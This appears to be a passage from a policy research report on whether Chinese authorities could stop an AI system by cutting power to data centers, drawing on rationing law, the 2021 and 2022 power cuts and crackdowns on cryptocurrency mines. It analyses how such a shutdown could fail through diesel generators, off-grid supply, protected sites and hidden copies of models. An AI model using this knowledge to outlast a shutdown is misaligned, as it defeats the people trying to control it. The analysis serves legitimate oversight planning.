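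State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary asked for the city's 2023 winter power-rationing plan, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization compiled it, the city government agreed to it, and the commission sent it back to the company to carry out. Under the commission's notice, *2023 年上海市迎峰度冬有序用电方案* (2024), the company must ration power without disconnecting anyone. Shenzhen's plan, the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市 2024 年电力负荷管理实施方案* (2024), divides the listed users into groups by day. Both plans are meant to share out a shortage with as little harm as possible, whereas a government trying to stop an AI system would want to cut one customer's power to zero and keep it there.

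In principle, the harshest form of rationing under the load-management measures can restrict part or all of a user's demand during a set period. The measures forbid officials to abuse it or to impose it on all users alike in the name of energy-saving targets, as some provinces did in 2021.

The table sets out the compulsory routes. The first four come from the load-management measures and the last from the Electricity Law.

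| Route | Ground | Who decides | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly power use | A foreseeable shortage that nothing else can cover | Provincial power department, after reporting to the provincial government | At least one day |
| Wider emergency plan | Extreme weather or disaster makes the shortage too large for the ordinary plan | Local power departments, with the provincial government's consent | None required |
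| Emergency shedding list | An emergency on the grid | Grid company, following a list approved beforehand | None required |
| Cut-off for defying rationing | A serious breach that may endanger the grid | Grid company, after reporting to the government | Ordinary cut-off procedure |
| Suspension for misuse | Serious harm to the supply, or refusal to stop | Electricity department | In advance |

The emergency shedding list is the quickest of these because the dispatcher already has it and can use it without asking anyone. But it ranks users by how little their loss would harm the grid and the public, and a data center may be far down the list. Using it against one site would also mean declaring a grid emergency that didn't exist.

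Officials could go further only while their province had a real power shortage. They could then put a data center on the rationing list, give it a quota of zero and, if it kept running on grid power, have the company cut it off. Each step has a basis in the measures. The operator would hear about it a day ahead.

### Where data centers stand on the lists

The load-management measures list the users officials must protect, and data centers aren't among them. The list includes emergency services, the main Party, government and military bodies, broadcasters, telecommunications, transport, hospitals, schools, financial institutions, water and heating, homes and farms, "national key projects" and the arms industry.

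Many data centers could claim a place anyway. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the state telephone companies, own a large part of the country's data center capacity and would presumably count as telecommunications. A bank's data center could qualify as part of a financial institution, and a building in an official computing hub might count as a national key project. The case is weaker for a private AI company's data center, and local officials would decide it.

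Some cities add their own priority categories. Shanghai's plan gives priority to "strategic emerging industries", and the official classification of those industries includes AI and cloud computing. An AI developer in Shanghai may therefore have a better claim to electricity in a shortage than a cement works.

The measures also list users that officials should restrict first, including illegal projects, firms that exceed mandatory energy limits, decorative lighting and industries that the NDRC's catalog marks for elimination. An inefficient data center could fall into this group. So could any activity that Beijing prohibited, as it did with cryptocurrency mining. The catalog does not currently mark any AI activity for elimination. If the NDRC added a certain kind of AI training to that category, the sites doing it would move from the middle of the list to the top. The change would take weeks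 or months, so it would suit a ban on training better than an emergency.

### Switching equipment from a distance

Chinese grid companies are building systems that let them switch off a customer's equipment remotely. A load-management device on the customer's premises records consumption and can act on the company's commands. The 2023 measures aim to eventually cover every customer supplied at 10 kilovolts or more (6 kilovolts in some places), which would include any sizable data center. They give no deadline, and each area sets its own yearly target.

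The rationing plans cover a very large load. *需求侧资源潜力评估与开发利用路径* (2025), a report on flexible demand in Jiangsu, the province north of Shanghai, puts peak load there in the summer of 2025 at more than 155 gigawatts. Jiangsu's rationing plan must therefore cover about 46 gigawatts. Each 5 percent step is nearly 8 gigawatts, more than all the AI data centers outside the United States drew in 2024. If Jiangsu can cut 8 gigawatts of factory load in an orderly way, its grid can cope with losing a few data centers.

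It is less certain that the remote switches can cut power to the computers. The customer pays for changes to its own switches and signs an agreement with the grid company on which loads are connected to the remote system. The measures forbid connecting "security load", the supply needed to prevent injury or serious equipment damage when the rest is cut off. This exemption is intended for chemical plants and mines, but a data center operator could argue that its cooling and perhaps its storage systems also qualify.

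Jiangsu seems to have started with electricity users other than data centers. The 2025 report recommends making factories, electric cars, air conditioning and customers' batteries flexible first, and data centers later. A draft notice on fast load response from the Jiangsu Development and Reform Commission, *省发展改革委关于开展负荷快速响应能力建设工作的通知*, encourages owners of batteries, air conditioning and car chargers to accept direct control by the grid company. Large factories may choose between direct control and operating their own switches when the company asks.

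A complete disconnection depends little on the load-management system, because the grid company can open its own switches on the line that feeds the site without touching the customer's equipment. The system is useful for a partial cut, such as holding a data center to 10 percent of its normal demand so that its security systems and storage stay on while most of the chips go off. The operator could still make up the difference with diesel generators.

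In a shortage, the government would want those diesel generators running. The measures require emergency generators, and coal plants that companies own for their own use, to run at full output whenever the dispatch center asks. Like the American emergency orders, this requirement uses backup power to increase the supply for everyone else. If officials used the standard rationing procedure against a rogue AI, the data center's backup generators would keep the AI running.

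### A legal basis for stopping AI

Neither the Electricity Law nor the load-management measures mention AI or provide for stopping it by cutting power. The 2023 rules on generative AI require the company that provides the service to stop unlawful output, and give the grid no role. The analysis below is inferred from laws written for other purposes.

The most promising law for ordering a cut is the Emergency Response Law. After a "social security incident", a category meant for riots and terrorist attacks, it lets the government in charge take control of fuel, gas, electricity and water supplies in a particular area. One decision could then cover a data center's grid connection, diesel deliveries and gas pipeline. Nobody has tested whether an AI out of its owner's control counts as such an incident, but it would be easy to argue that it does if the AI were attacking hospitals or power stations.

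How soon a data center stops depends heavily on which law officials use. Under orderly power use, a site with 12 hours of diesel gets a day's notice, so it can run for at least 36 hours even if the province declares the shortage at once. Under emergency powers, the same site would stop 15 hours after officials start work if they need two hours to decide and pass the order down, and the grid company needs one more to open the switches. If the police also keep the generators off, the site would stop when its batteries run down, a little over three hours after officials start work. The two hours and the one hour are guesses. The other figures are typical or minimum values, and a site with more fuel would run for longer.

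### Whether state ownership makes a cut easy

Party appointments and criminal law, as well as share ownership, support the case that a cut would be easy to order. The Communist Party appoints both the head of State Grid and the provincial governors, so an order from the Party leadership reaches the grid company and the government department that supervises it at the same time. Under Article 74 of the Electricity Law, dispatch staff can go to prison if they disobey an instruction and cause a major accident as a result. Managers in the chain of command have little to gain by seeking further legal advice.

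Chinese courts are unlikely to stop or delay a power cut. A lawsuit against an official order doesn't suspend it unless the court or the agency agrees, and the courts work under Party leadership. Colgan and colleagues expect a shutdown in the United States to go through a judge, whereas a judge in China would most likely learn of it only afterwards.

Provincial interests work against a cut. Provinces compete for data centers, give them cheap land and power, and count the investment toward their growth. The officials who write the rationing lists work for these same governments, and in Inner Mongolia the regional government also owns the grid company. If Beijing asked for a quiet, gradual reduction in AI computing, provinces could protect the data centers they favor by calling them key projects, and Beijing might take months to notice.

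The objection that provinces resist central orders is much weaker for a sudden order to disconnect ten named buildings. Governors who are slow to meet a policy target risk a poor evaluation, while defying a direct order in an emergency could end their careers. Provincial resistance is a reason to doubt that China could keep its AI capacity down for years through rationing, but it is weak evidence that an emergency shutdown would fail on the first night.

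The owners of the data centers could cause more delay than the provinces. The state telephone companies, like State Grid, belong to the central government and have the support of ministries. Cutting power to one of their data centers might also take down phone service, payments or government systems. Officials would want to find out what else was running there before they gave the order, and finding out could take longer than switching off the power.

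Neither the NDRC nor a provincial government could decide to cut power to military sites, because the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission. The load-management measures also protect the main military bodies and the arms industry. If the armed forces run AI on their own bases, a civilian list of data centers may well omit those bases. The grid company might recognize such a site, but its staff would probably know not to list it.

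State ownership removes most of the legal obstacles that delayed the American case. But a Chinese dispatcher, like an American one, cannot switch off a site that has its own power supply.

### Supply outside the public grid

Chinese companies have long built power plants for their own use, mostly coal plants at aluminum smelters, steelworks and chemical factories. Under Article 13 of the Electricity Law, a company whose plant isn't connected to the grid decides for itself how to use the power. A connected plant has to follow the dispatch center's instructions, so a dispatcher could, at least on paper, order it to shut down. Dispatchers have no such authority over an isolated plant.

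A data center powered by a coal plant next to it would be unusually hard to shut down from outside, because coal plants commonly keep weeks of fuel on site and have no pipeline to close. Few Chinese data centers are known to have such a plant, perhaps because grid power in the inland hubs is already cheap.

Direct renewable connections are more likely to spread. Since May 2025, the central government has allowed a wind or solar farm to supply a single user over a dedicated line. Data centers are among the users that want this, partly to meet their clean-power targets. If the project stays connected to the public grid, the user must take at least 30 percent of its yearly electricity from the farm and may take the rest from the grid.

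Such a site still depends on the grid. A 100-megawatt data center that takes 30 percent of its electricity from a solar farm receives 30 megawatts from it on average, almost all in daylight. Most solar and wind equipment also matches its frequency to the grid's and shuts down automatically when the grid voltage disappears. Unless the owner has installed large batteries and electronics that can set the frequency without the grid, opening the grid switches would stop the solar farm as well as the grid supply, and the data center would have to run on its diesel generators.

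The 2025 rules also allow projects with no grid connection. Running chips day and night on such a project is expensive because it needs enough batteries to last through the night and through calm, cloudy weather. The grid company would have nothing to disconnect, so the state would have to send people to the site to cut the power.

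## What China's power rationing of 2021 showed

In 2021, during one of China's worst power shortages in a decade, about two-thirds of its provinces restricted electricity to factories. In late September, grid companies in the northeast also cut off homes. Officials stopped factories across whole provinces, sometimes on the day they gave the order. The data center companies that have described that autumn reported little disruption. They started their diesel generators where grid supply ran short.

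### From Guangdong's factories to homes in the northeast

By the end of May, 21 cities in Guangdong, the southern manufacturing province, were rationing electricity to businesses. Exporters were busy after the pandemic, hot weather had increased air conditioning use, and low rainfall in Yunnan had reduced hydropower. Some businesses had to close for several days a week, and several bought portable generators (Murtaugh, 2021, *Cities Across China's Industrial Heartland Now Rationing Power*). Homes and public utilities kept their power.

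Stricter limits followed in September. S&P Global (2021) reported that Guangdong supplied industrial users on only two or three days a week and other customers on four or five. Jiangsu gave factories power for two days, then cut it for two. A steel executive there told Caixin (*How China Stumbled Into a Giant Energy Shortage*, 2021) that his plant had received an order on 11 September to close for more than two weeks. On 21 September, officials in Zhejiang ordered 161 textile and dyeing firms to stop at once and stay shut until the end of the month. A local industry expert said that cloth already in the dye vats would go to waste. Officials later let some firms reopen early.

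The northeast had the worst cuts. *Tight coal supply and climate-related control result in wide-spread power outages* (Peng and Dong, 2021) reports that Liaoning province had already rationed industrial power on a schedule for nearly two weeks, after imports from Inner Mongolia fell. Between 23 and 25 September, the province carried out three more rounds. Demand still exceeded supply, so the grid company made emergency cuts in 14 cities to keep the grid from collapsing. Households in Liaoning, Jilin and Heilongjiang lost power without notice. A State Grid employee told Caixin that cutting off homes was "a last-resort measure in a state of emergency".

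Published counts of the provinces that rationed power differ, mainly because the restrictions were spreading while people counted. On 25 September, Caixin's *Power Supply Squeeze Leads Several Chinese Provinces to Impose Restrictions* (2021) put the number at "a handful". Three days later, Peng and Dong counted 22. The Chinese news site Jiemian counted 20 since the end of August, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021). Both later counts are about two-thirds of the mainland's 31 provincial-level regions. Peng and Dong call all the measures load shedding, but most of them rationed power to industry. Jiemian found that only the northeast had cut off power to homes.

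### Coal shortages and energy targets

Many provinces were short of electricity. Power plants bought coal at market prices, but the state controlled most of the prices they charged for electricity. Coal prices had reportedly tripled in a year, so many plants lost money on every kilowatt-hour and had little reason to buy more fuel. One plant in Liaoning had enough coal for two days, and stocks across Hunan province would last nine days.

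Guangdong's shortage was about 7 gigawatts, or 5 percent of peak load, according to Peng and Dong, while Caixin puts it at 10 percent. Heat explains much of the shortage. Guangdong officials estimated that each extra degree Celsius adds 2 to 3 gigawatts of demand, and temperatures were 3 to 4 degrees higher than in earlier years, which implies 6 to 12 gigawatts of extra demand.

Other provinces restricted factories to meet energy targets. Under its "dual control" policy, Beijing limited each province's total energy use and required it to use less energy per unit of economic output. In August, the NDRC announced that about two-thirds of provinces had missed their goals for the first half of the year. It gave nine of them, including Jiangsu and Guangdong, its most serious warning, and ten others, including Zhejiang and Liaoning, a milder one. Some local governments then closed factories to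 improve their figures for the third quarter.

The business magazine Caijing, as summarized by Carbon Brief, attributed the rationing in Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Yunnan to the targets, and in Guangdong, Hunan and Anhui to shortages. Shortages also led to rationing in the three northeastern provinces. Liaoning's government blamed a drop in wind power, but Peng and Dong doubt this because wind supplied less than 8 percent of the province's electricity. Twelve of the 22 provinces on their list gave a lack of coal as the main reason for rationing. The two causes overlapped in some provinces, since Guangdong was also under a warning and Yunnan's reservoirs were low.

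The factory closures in Zhejiang are a closer precedent for cutting off AI data centers than the blackouts in Liaoning, because Zhejiang officials stopped named firms to meet a policy goal, apparently without needing the electricity for anyone else.

### Why the premier rebuked the provinces

In October, Premier Li Keqiang, then China's second-ranking leader, criticized provincial governments for "one-size-fits-all" power cuts and said they "must not jump the gun" on carbon targets. He was speaking to the National Energy Commission, with all four vice-premiers and the head of the NDRC present, according to the South China Morning Post's *China power crisis*.

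Beijing rebuked the provinces, but the officials who closed factories in Zhejiang were trying, late and clumsily, to meet Beijing's own targets. Most provinces had let those targets slip for half a year. One public warning from the NDRC in August was enough for Jiangsu and Zhejiang to start closing steel mills and dye works within about five weeks, by 21 September.

Beijing found it harder to moderate the cuts. On 16 September the NDRC sent every province a plan to make the targets more flexible, partly because some had resorted to rationing electricity. Zhejiang still gave its order to the textile firms five days later.

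If Beijing ordered provinces to shut down AI computing, the same incentives could lead officials to cut more than it asked for. A city government afraid of missing an AI site might disconnect every large data center in its area, including those that hold hospital records or process payments. This approach would miss few AI sites but do great damage, and Beijing might need weeks to get the other data centers reconnected.

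It isn't clear how much the rebuke did to end the rationing. In the same month, the government let coal-fired power prices rise up to 20 percent above the benchmark, instead of the previous limit of 10 percent, which gave plant operators a reason to buy coal and generate more. Mines also increased production. By mid-November, supply was almost back to normal for at least one large data center company. Li had a motive to blame the provinces, since the central government's price controls had contributed to the shortage.

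### Sichuan's factories in August 2022

Sichuan, in the southwest, has China's largest hydropower fleet. In August 2022, a drought reduced its output while a heatwave pushed the province's peak load more than 25 percent above the previous August's. IHS Markit's *Dual extremes led to severe power shortage in Sichuan, China* (2022) reports that officials told energy-intensive factories with a combined load of nearly 7 gigawatts to suspend production from 14 to 20 August, and then extended the order.

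Sichuan's economic department and State Grid's Sichuan subsidiary issued the notice jointly. It covered all industrial users in 19 cities and prefectures, every one in the province except Panzhihua and Liangshan, according to China Daily's *Sichuan cuts industrial power to support residents* (2022). China Daily dates the notice to a Monday, and Global Times' *Firms in Sichuan see limited impact from industrial power cuts* (2022) dates the wider cuts to Monday 15 August, so most factories probably had a day's warning or less.

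When that wasn't enough, the provincial government declared its highest level of energy emergency on 21 August (Caixin, *Southwest Chinese Province Extends Factory Power Cuts*, 2022). Officials also told offices and shops to save electricity (Crisis24, *Power crisis likely to persist in parts of Sichuan Province*, 2022). In Chengdu, the provincial capital, office buildings switched off their central air conditioning so that people could keep theirs on at home, and Foxconn, which assembles Apple products, temporarily closed its factory (That's, *Why Is Southwest China's Chengdu Rationing Electricity*, 2022).

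An industry's importance to the national economy seems to have given it little protection. Sichuan is a major producer of semiconductors, solar panels and lithium, but none of the companies quoted in *Limited impact seen from Sichuan power rationing* (Zheng and Fan, 2022) claimed an exemption. The article quotes company representatives and analysts who expected only a short interruption. They may have played down the disruption, since the article appeared in a state newspaper and listed companies rarely want to alarm investors.

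### How fast the cuts took effect

The cases differ in speed and precision.

| Case | Warning | Who lost power or had to stop | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong, 2021 | Weekly schedule | Businesses; at the strictest, factories had power two or three days a week | 66 days of rationing over the year |
| Zhejiang, from 21 September 2021 | None | 161 textile and dyeing firms | Up to ten days |
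| Liaoning, from 23 September 2021 | None | Homes and businesses in 14 cities | Several days |
| Sichuan, from mid-August 2022 | Probably a day or less | All industrial users in 19 cities and prefectures | A week, then extended |

Caixin's *Guangdong Power Rationing Totaled 66 Days in 2021* (2022) reports the provincial government's count of days with rationing that year. An individual factory may have lost power on far fewer than 66 days.

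Liaoning probably had the fastest cuts, because dispatchers have only minutes to act when a grid is close to collapse, and they can open switches without asking customers. But they blacked out areas rather than particular customers, and local media reported that hospitals and schools lost power during that month's cuts, although both are meant to have priority. In Zhejiang, officials gave a precise order, but factory owners had to stop production themselves, and the published accounts don't mention the grid company disconnecting anyone. None of the four cases was both as precise and as fast as an emergency shutdown of one data center would need to be.

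These accounts also don't explain how officials checked that factories had obeyed. The grid company could tell from its meters whether a plant was still drawing power from the grid, but not whether it was running on a generator, and many firms were buying or considering one. Officials had no reason to mind generators during a shortage, but had more reason to object to them under the energy targets, because diesel counts as energy too.

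### Data centers switched to diesel

GDS Holdings (2021), one of China's largest data center companies, told investors in November that it had spent 19 million yuan on backup power between July and September because grid supply had been limited. Each kilowatt-hour cost about three times as much as grid power, which typically cost the company 0.65 yuan in China's biggest markets. From these figures, the generators produced roughly

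$$\frac{19{,}000{,}000}{3 \times 0.65} \approx 9.7 \text{ million kilowatt-hours.}$$

The company also said that 30,000 gigawatt-hours was more than seven times its annual consumption, which implies that it used close to 12 million kilowatt-hours a day. Its generators therefore supplied about 1 percent of its electricity that quarter, enough to run all its data centers for most of a day. If Guangdong had put the company's sites there on the same schedule as factories, they would have needed diesel four or five days a week, and the bill would probably have been much higher. But a few sites could still have had long cuts, since the same amount of energy would run a single 20-megawatt data center for 20 days.

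At 0.26 liters per kilowatt-hour, the rate used earlier, the company needed about 2.5 million liters of diesel over the quarter, or about 70 tanker loads. The higher cost would hardly deter an AI developer either. Running a 100-megawatt site on diesel would cost about 3 million yuan a day more than running it on grid power, nearly $500,000 at the exchange rate of the time.

Other companies gave similar accounts. The chief financial officer of VNET, which had more than 32 data centers, said that those in affected areas "had to burn diesel", and that the restrictions varied by region and even by data center. The cost did not noticeably change the company's profit margin. In *CD Q3 2021 Earnings Call*, Chindata described the effect on its operations as "next to zero" and attributed this to its choice of regions with plentiful energy.

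All three companies were speaking to investors and had an incentive to play down their problems. But they couldn't easily have hidden a long shutdown, because customers would have noticed and claimed compensation. The restrictions did slow growth. The chief executive of GDS Holdings said the energy shortage had led many customers to postpone installing new servers.

So officials in 2021 seem neither to have exempted all data centers nor to have shut them all down. The evidence comes from only three companies, none of which named the sites that lost grid power, and it doesn't cover data centers that state telephone companies or technology firms ran for themselves. There is even less evidence for Sichuan in 2022. The notice there applied to industrial users, and a data center might instead count as a service business or as telecommunications, but that is a guess from the wording.

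Guangdong came closer to ordering data centers to shut, though for a different reason. In June and October 2021, its energy bureau issued notices about data centers that had never passed the required review of their energy use. According to GDS Holdings' annual report, officials were to order these sites to close if they didn't fix the problem by a deadline. Apart from that year's campaign against cryptocurrency mines, the notices are the clearest sign that a Chinese province was willing to close data centers over their electricity use. The deadlines would make this method too slow for an emergency.

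### Applying the evidence to AI data centers

The rationing is strong evidence that Chinese officials can get orders to large electricity users and that most users obey. The owners of the dye works stopped production even though stopping ruined their cloth, and some small manufacturers had to sell assets to survive. An AI company's managers would have at least as much to fear from refusing an order. The size of the load would not be an obstacle either, since the load Sichuan suspended in August 2022 equals that of seventy 100-megawatt data centers.

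Losing grid power usually stops a dye works or steel mill, which rarely has generators that can carry its full load, but most commercial data centers switch to diesel and keep running. The switch to diesel suited officials in 2021, because they only wanted to reduce demand on the grid.

If officials had wanted to stop the computing itself, the closest precedent would have been the order to the dye works in Zhejiang, which worked because the owners obeyed. The rationing offers almost no evidence about what happens when an operator refuses or can't be reached. No published account from 2021 or 2022 describes officials cutting a data center's grid supply and then preventing it from using its generators.

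A state might be able to use environmental rules to restrict generators. In October 2021, Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, reminded Japanese firms in China in its newsletter *広州環境問題相談室 環境情報メルマガ 10月号* that they had to control generator exhaust and keep noise to 60 decibels, or 50 near homes. A city could enforce such limits against a data center that ran its generators for days, though probably only after several inspections.

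At a site without generators, a weekly rationing schedule like Guangdong's would only slow a training run, since the run could resume from a checkpoint after each cut. With power on three days a week, training would take a little more than twice as long. That might suit a government that wanted to slow AI development, but not one that needed to keep a system off.

### Changes in rationing since 2021

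In 2023 the NDRC banned blanket rationing to meet energy targets, so a province that wanted to repeat Zhejiang's factory closures would need another legal basis. The September 2021 plan also gave the central government the right to manage the energy use of "key national projects". If Beijing puts a large AI data center in that category, provincial officials may hesitate to restrict it without asking the central government first.

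Sichuan set a target of covering 3 percent of its peak load through demand response by 2025. Han and Chia (2022) estimated that this would save about 2 gigawatts in summer. That is less than a third of the load the province suspended during the August 2022 drought, so another drought as severe could still lead to compulsory cuts.

Official plans such as Shenzhen's still include schedules like those of 2021, and yearly rehearsals should make compulsory cuts quicker and more orderly than they were that year. AI data centers have also grown much larger than most of the sites that switched to diesel in autumn 2021. Chindata's customers were using 268 megawatts across all its data centers that September, and a single AI campus can now draw more than that. An official who needs to cut a few hundred megawatts in a shortage might find it easier to call one such campus than hundreds of small factories.

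## What happened when states cut power to cryptocurrency mines

In 2021, the year of the power rationing, Chinese officials also cut off electricity to cryptocurrency mines to shut them down completely. Kazakhstan and Iceland cut supplies to mines the following winter. These are the closest recorded precedents for cutting off power to AI data centers.

A mine is a building full of specialized computers that guess numbers around the clock. The bitcoin network pays whoever first guesses a number that fits its rules, so miners run as many machines as they can afford to power. Electricity is their biggest operating expense, according to Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022). Miners measure their guessing speed, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

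### China's closures of May to July 2021

China's campaign began on 21 May 2021, when the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee, chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He, promised to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour", according to South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. The committee's main concern was financial risk, though the government was also considering its clean-energy goals.

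The provinces had to work out what the statement required. Inner Mongolia's planners responded on 25 May. In mid-June, news sites reported a ban in Yunnan, then withdrew the story because the notice behind it seemed fake. Yunnan's energy bureau had instead told officials to act against mines that bypassed the state grid by buying directly from power stations (Fortune (2021)).

Sichuan, which had been lenient toward mines, gave the clearest order. On Friday 18 June, its Development and Reform Commission and energy bureau jointly ordered State Grid's Sichuan branch to close 26 suspected mining companies by Sunday. Power companies also had to search their customer lists for other mines, immediately cut off any they found and report by 25 June. The commission would track electricity use and report daily, according to Ye and Feng in *China’s cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province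 orders a stop to mining*.

Power to the Sichuan mines went off in the early hours of Sunday, China Daily reported. A former miner told the news agency AFP that they had "closed everything", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2021). Sichuan took four weeks to turn the central statement into an order, and the power companies carried it out in less than two days. Officials acted before detailed national law was in place. Ten central agencies issued the main national notice on virtual currencies only in September.

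The speed of the power cut in Sichuan depended on having a list of mines. State Grid's Sichuan branch had already inspected the 26 sites, and their owners had tried to work with the government by registering and moving into designated industrial zones, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining*. The mines that had cooperated were therefore the easiest to cut off.

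The provincial government also told state-owned power producers to stop supplying mines, which they could have kept doing if only the grid company had been given an order. The Block expected the order to be less effective against small mines, which could buy from small private power plants.

### How many mines stopped

The best-known data on where miners are located come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge. Most miners join pools, which combine many owners' machines and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address from which each owner connects. According to the Centre's *Methodology*, three or four pools convert these addresses into country totals. This sample covers 32 to 38 percent of the network, and the researchers extrapolate from it to the whole.

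A miner can defeat this method with a virtual private network (VPN) or another proxy, which can make a machine in Sichuan appear to be in Germany. Proxies don't affect estimates of the network's total hashrate, because analysts calculate it from how quickly miners find valid numbers.

Worldwide bitcoin mining fell by 38 percent in June 2021. Rauchs (2021) notes in *Geographic shift* that this was roughly China's share before the closures, which suggests that Chinese miners stopped at about the same time. China had hosted 75.5 percent of bitcoin mining in September 2019, but its share was already falling sharply before the ban. The mining pools reported no mining in China for July and August 2021.

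Then, in September, China's reported share jumped to 22.3 percent, or 30.5 EH/s. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes the return to underground mines, many of them small, scattered and off the public grid. According to the report, miners probably could not have built or found so many hidden sites in a month. More likely, many had kept running behind foreign proxies, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones. They had a reason to switch back, because a distant proxy slows a miner's connection and costs some revenue.

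The Cambridge figures imply that the whole network grew by 16 EH/s, from about 121 in August to 137 in September. Even if all that growth was in China, more than 14 of the 30.5 EH/s attributed to China in September must already have been running there in August but attributed to other countries, unless many machines elsewhere stopped that month. China's true share in August would then have been at least 12 percent.

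These figures give a crude estimate of how complete China's shutdown was. If China had 38 percent of a network of about 150 EH/s, the network's size in January 2021, it started with 57 EH/s. Officials stopped most of this mining within weeks. With 14 EH/s still running in August, the shutdown was at most about 75 percent complete. By January 2022, seven months after the shutdown, China was back to roughly 40 EH/s, so only about 30 percent of the original mining was still off.

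### Where the machines went

Chinese miners sold their machines or shipped them abroad. The table gives each country's share of the global hashrate in the Cambridge data.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Germany and Ireland | – | 9.2% | 5.0% |

The last row probably consists almost entirely of disguised machines, since the Cambridge researchers know of no meaningful mining in either country.

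By early September 2021, the global hashrate had risen as much as 55 percent from its July low. An executive at the mining company BIT Mining said Chinese miners may have begun restarting their machines overseas (Fortune (2021)). By 21 December, the network was almost back to its pre-ban size. China had cut the power but let owners keep their machines, so the worldwide effect lasted about six months.

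### Mining in China in 2025 and 2026

More than five years after the closures, China is still the third-largest mining country. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates its share at 12.2 percent in June 2026, or about 115 EH/s. The mining company Luxor, which publishes these estimates, combines pool data with machine sales and the use of mining control software, so its figures are not directly comparable with Cambridge's.

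Much of this mining is in Xinjiang, in the far northwest, where officials carried out inspections in December 2025. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cites industry sources who said as much as 100 EH/s was going offline. The network's hashrate fell that weekend, but a cold snap in the United States had forced mines there to reduce power at the same time. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) compared the pools individually and found a lasting loss of only about 20 EH/s. Some miners may have switched off during the inspections and restarted afterwards.

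Harper's figures imply that mines use 13 megawatts for each exahash per second. At that rate, the mines still running in China in June 2026 drew about 1.5 gigawatts, enough to run a million GPUs. They probably drew more, because only very efficient machines need so little power.

Someone in the power industry probably noticed a load that large, even though it was spread across many sites. TheEnergyMag suggests that officials tolerated mining in remote parts of Xinjiang as long as the operators kept quiet, and that boasting on social media may have prompted the inspections. If so, mining continued despite the ban as much because local officials tolerated it as because miners disguised it.

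Beijing repeated its instructions on 6 February 2026, when the central bank and seven other agencies replaced the 2021 notice. 廖 and 夏 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* that the new notice keeps most of the old wording, including the duty to find and close existing mines and the ban on new ones. China's hashrate in June was 8 percent lower than a year earlier. Philpot attributes this to enforcement in Xinjiang, but low bitcoin prices were also driving miners out of business in many countries.

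### Kazakhstan's cut in January 2022

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power and took in many of the mining machines that left China. Its electricity consumption rose 8 percent in 2021, compared with 1 or 2 percent in a normal year. In September the government began rationing power to 50 registered miners (Fortune, 2022).

On 21 January 2022, Kazakhstan's national grid operator, KEGOC, wrote in a memo that it had "completely canceled" supply to miners from 24 January until midnight on 31 January. That gave miners three days' notice at most. CoinDesk confirmed the cut with three people in the industry (*Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January*, 2022). Neftegaz.RU reported that the head of the miners' association said the power had already stopped on 17 January and put the losses at around $1 million a day.

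The grid still failed on 25 January, when a major line disconnected and southern Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan lost power for about twelve hours, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*.

The order reached the 69 registered mining companies, whose addresses the authorities knew. Its effect on unregistered mines, which the government was only starting to pursue, is less clear. If every mine had been off for the last week of January, the average hash rate for the month should have fallen by about a quarter. Cambridge's January figure, 24.8 EH/s, was only 9 percent below the October peak, even though the government had also shut down the internet for a week that month. Many mines may have kept running, or new ones may have opened since October. The pool data may also be too coarse to show a short stop.

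Longer pressure had more effect. By June 2026, Kazakhstan's hashrate had fallen to about 15 EH/s, a decline that Philpot attributes to years of electricity rationing, compulsory coin sales and a crackdown on illegal operators.

### Iceland's contracts

On 7 December 2021, Iceland's state-owned power producer, Landsvirkjun, reduced deliveries under its existing contracts to some data centers, aluminum smelters and fish meal factories. It did so because its reservoirs were low, a power station had malfunctioned and electricity from another producer was late. The reduction took effect immediately, and the company turned away all new mining customers (Bloomberg's *Iceland Cuts Power to Industry, Turns Away New Bitcoin Miners*).

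The cuts applied to large customers whose short-term contracts allowed Landsvirkjun to curtail their supply, according to Finbold. Landsvirkjun reduced deliveries to these customers without disconnecting them, and it did not cut deliveries to customers with guaranteed supply. The Icelandic case is therefore evidence of how quickly a supplier can reduce power under such contracts, but not of how completely a state can stop computing.

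A state-owned supplier could write a similar clause into its contracts with AI data centers, so that officials wouldn't need emergency powers. Developers would probably resist unless they had no other source of power.

### How far AI data centers resemble mines

Mines stop quickly because their owners have little reason to buy generators. At the price GDS Holdings paid for diesel power in 2021, a miner would usually lose money on every coin. During an outage, the miner loses only the coins the machines would have earned. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, says mines "can power down in an instant", which the AI sites replacing them can't yet do. His company sells services to miners, but most commercial data centers have backup power, which supports his point.

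Owners of AI data centers also have far more money at stake than owners of mines. A mine costs $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt to build, and an AI data center costs $8 million to $15 million, according to Frances (2026) in *Bitcoin News Today*. At 100 megawatts, the mine would cost at most $100 million and the data center at least $800 million. The data center's owners can therefore more easily justify paying for generators and for lawyers to contest a power cut.

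However, an operator can't hide a large AI site the way a miner can hide a mine. Each mining machine in the Xinjiang reports drew about 3 kilowatts and could work on its own, so an owner could spread them across sheds and small hydropower stations. The chips in a frontier training run need very fast links between them, so they are usually in one place. The hidden mining that undid much of China's ban is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after a state cut power to a training campus.

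China's crackdown on bitcoin mining is a much better guide to what would happen with finished models, many of which could run on the power that ten mining machines use. A government trying to stop every copy of a model might have no more success than China had in stopping bitcoin mining, and the owners of hidden GPUs would have even less reason than bitcoin miners to attract attention.

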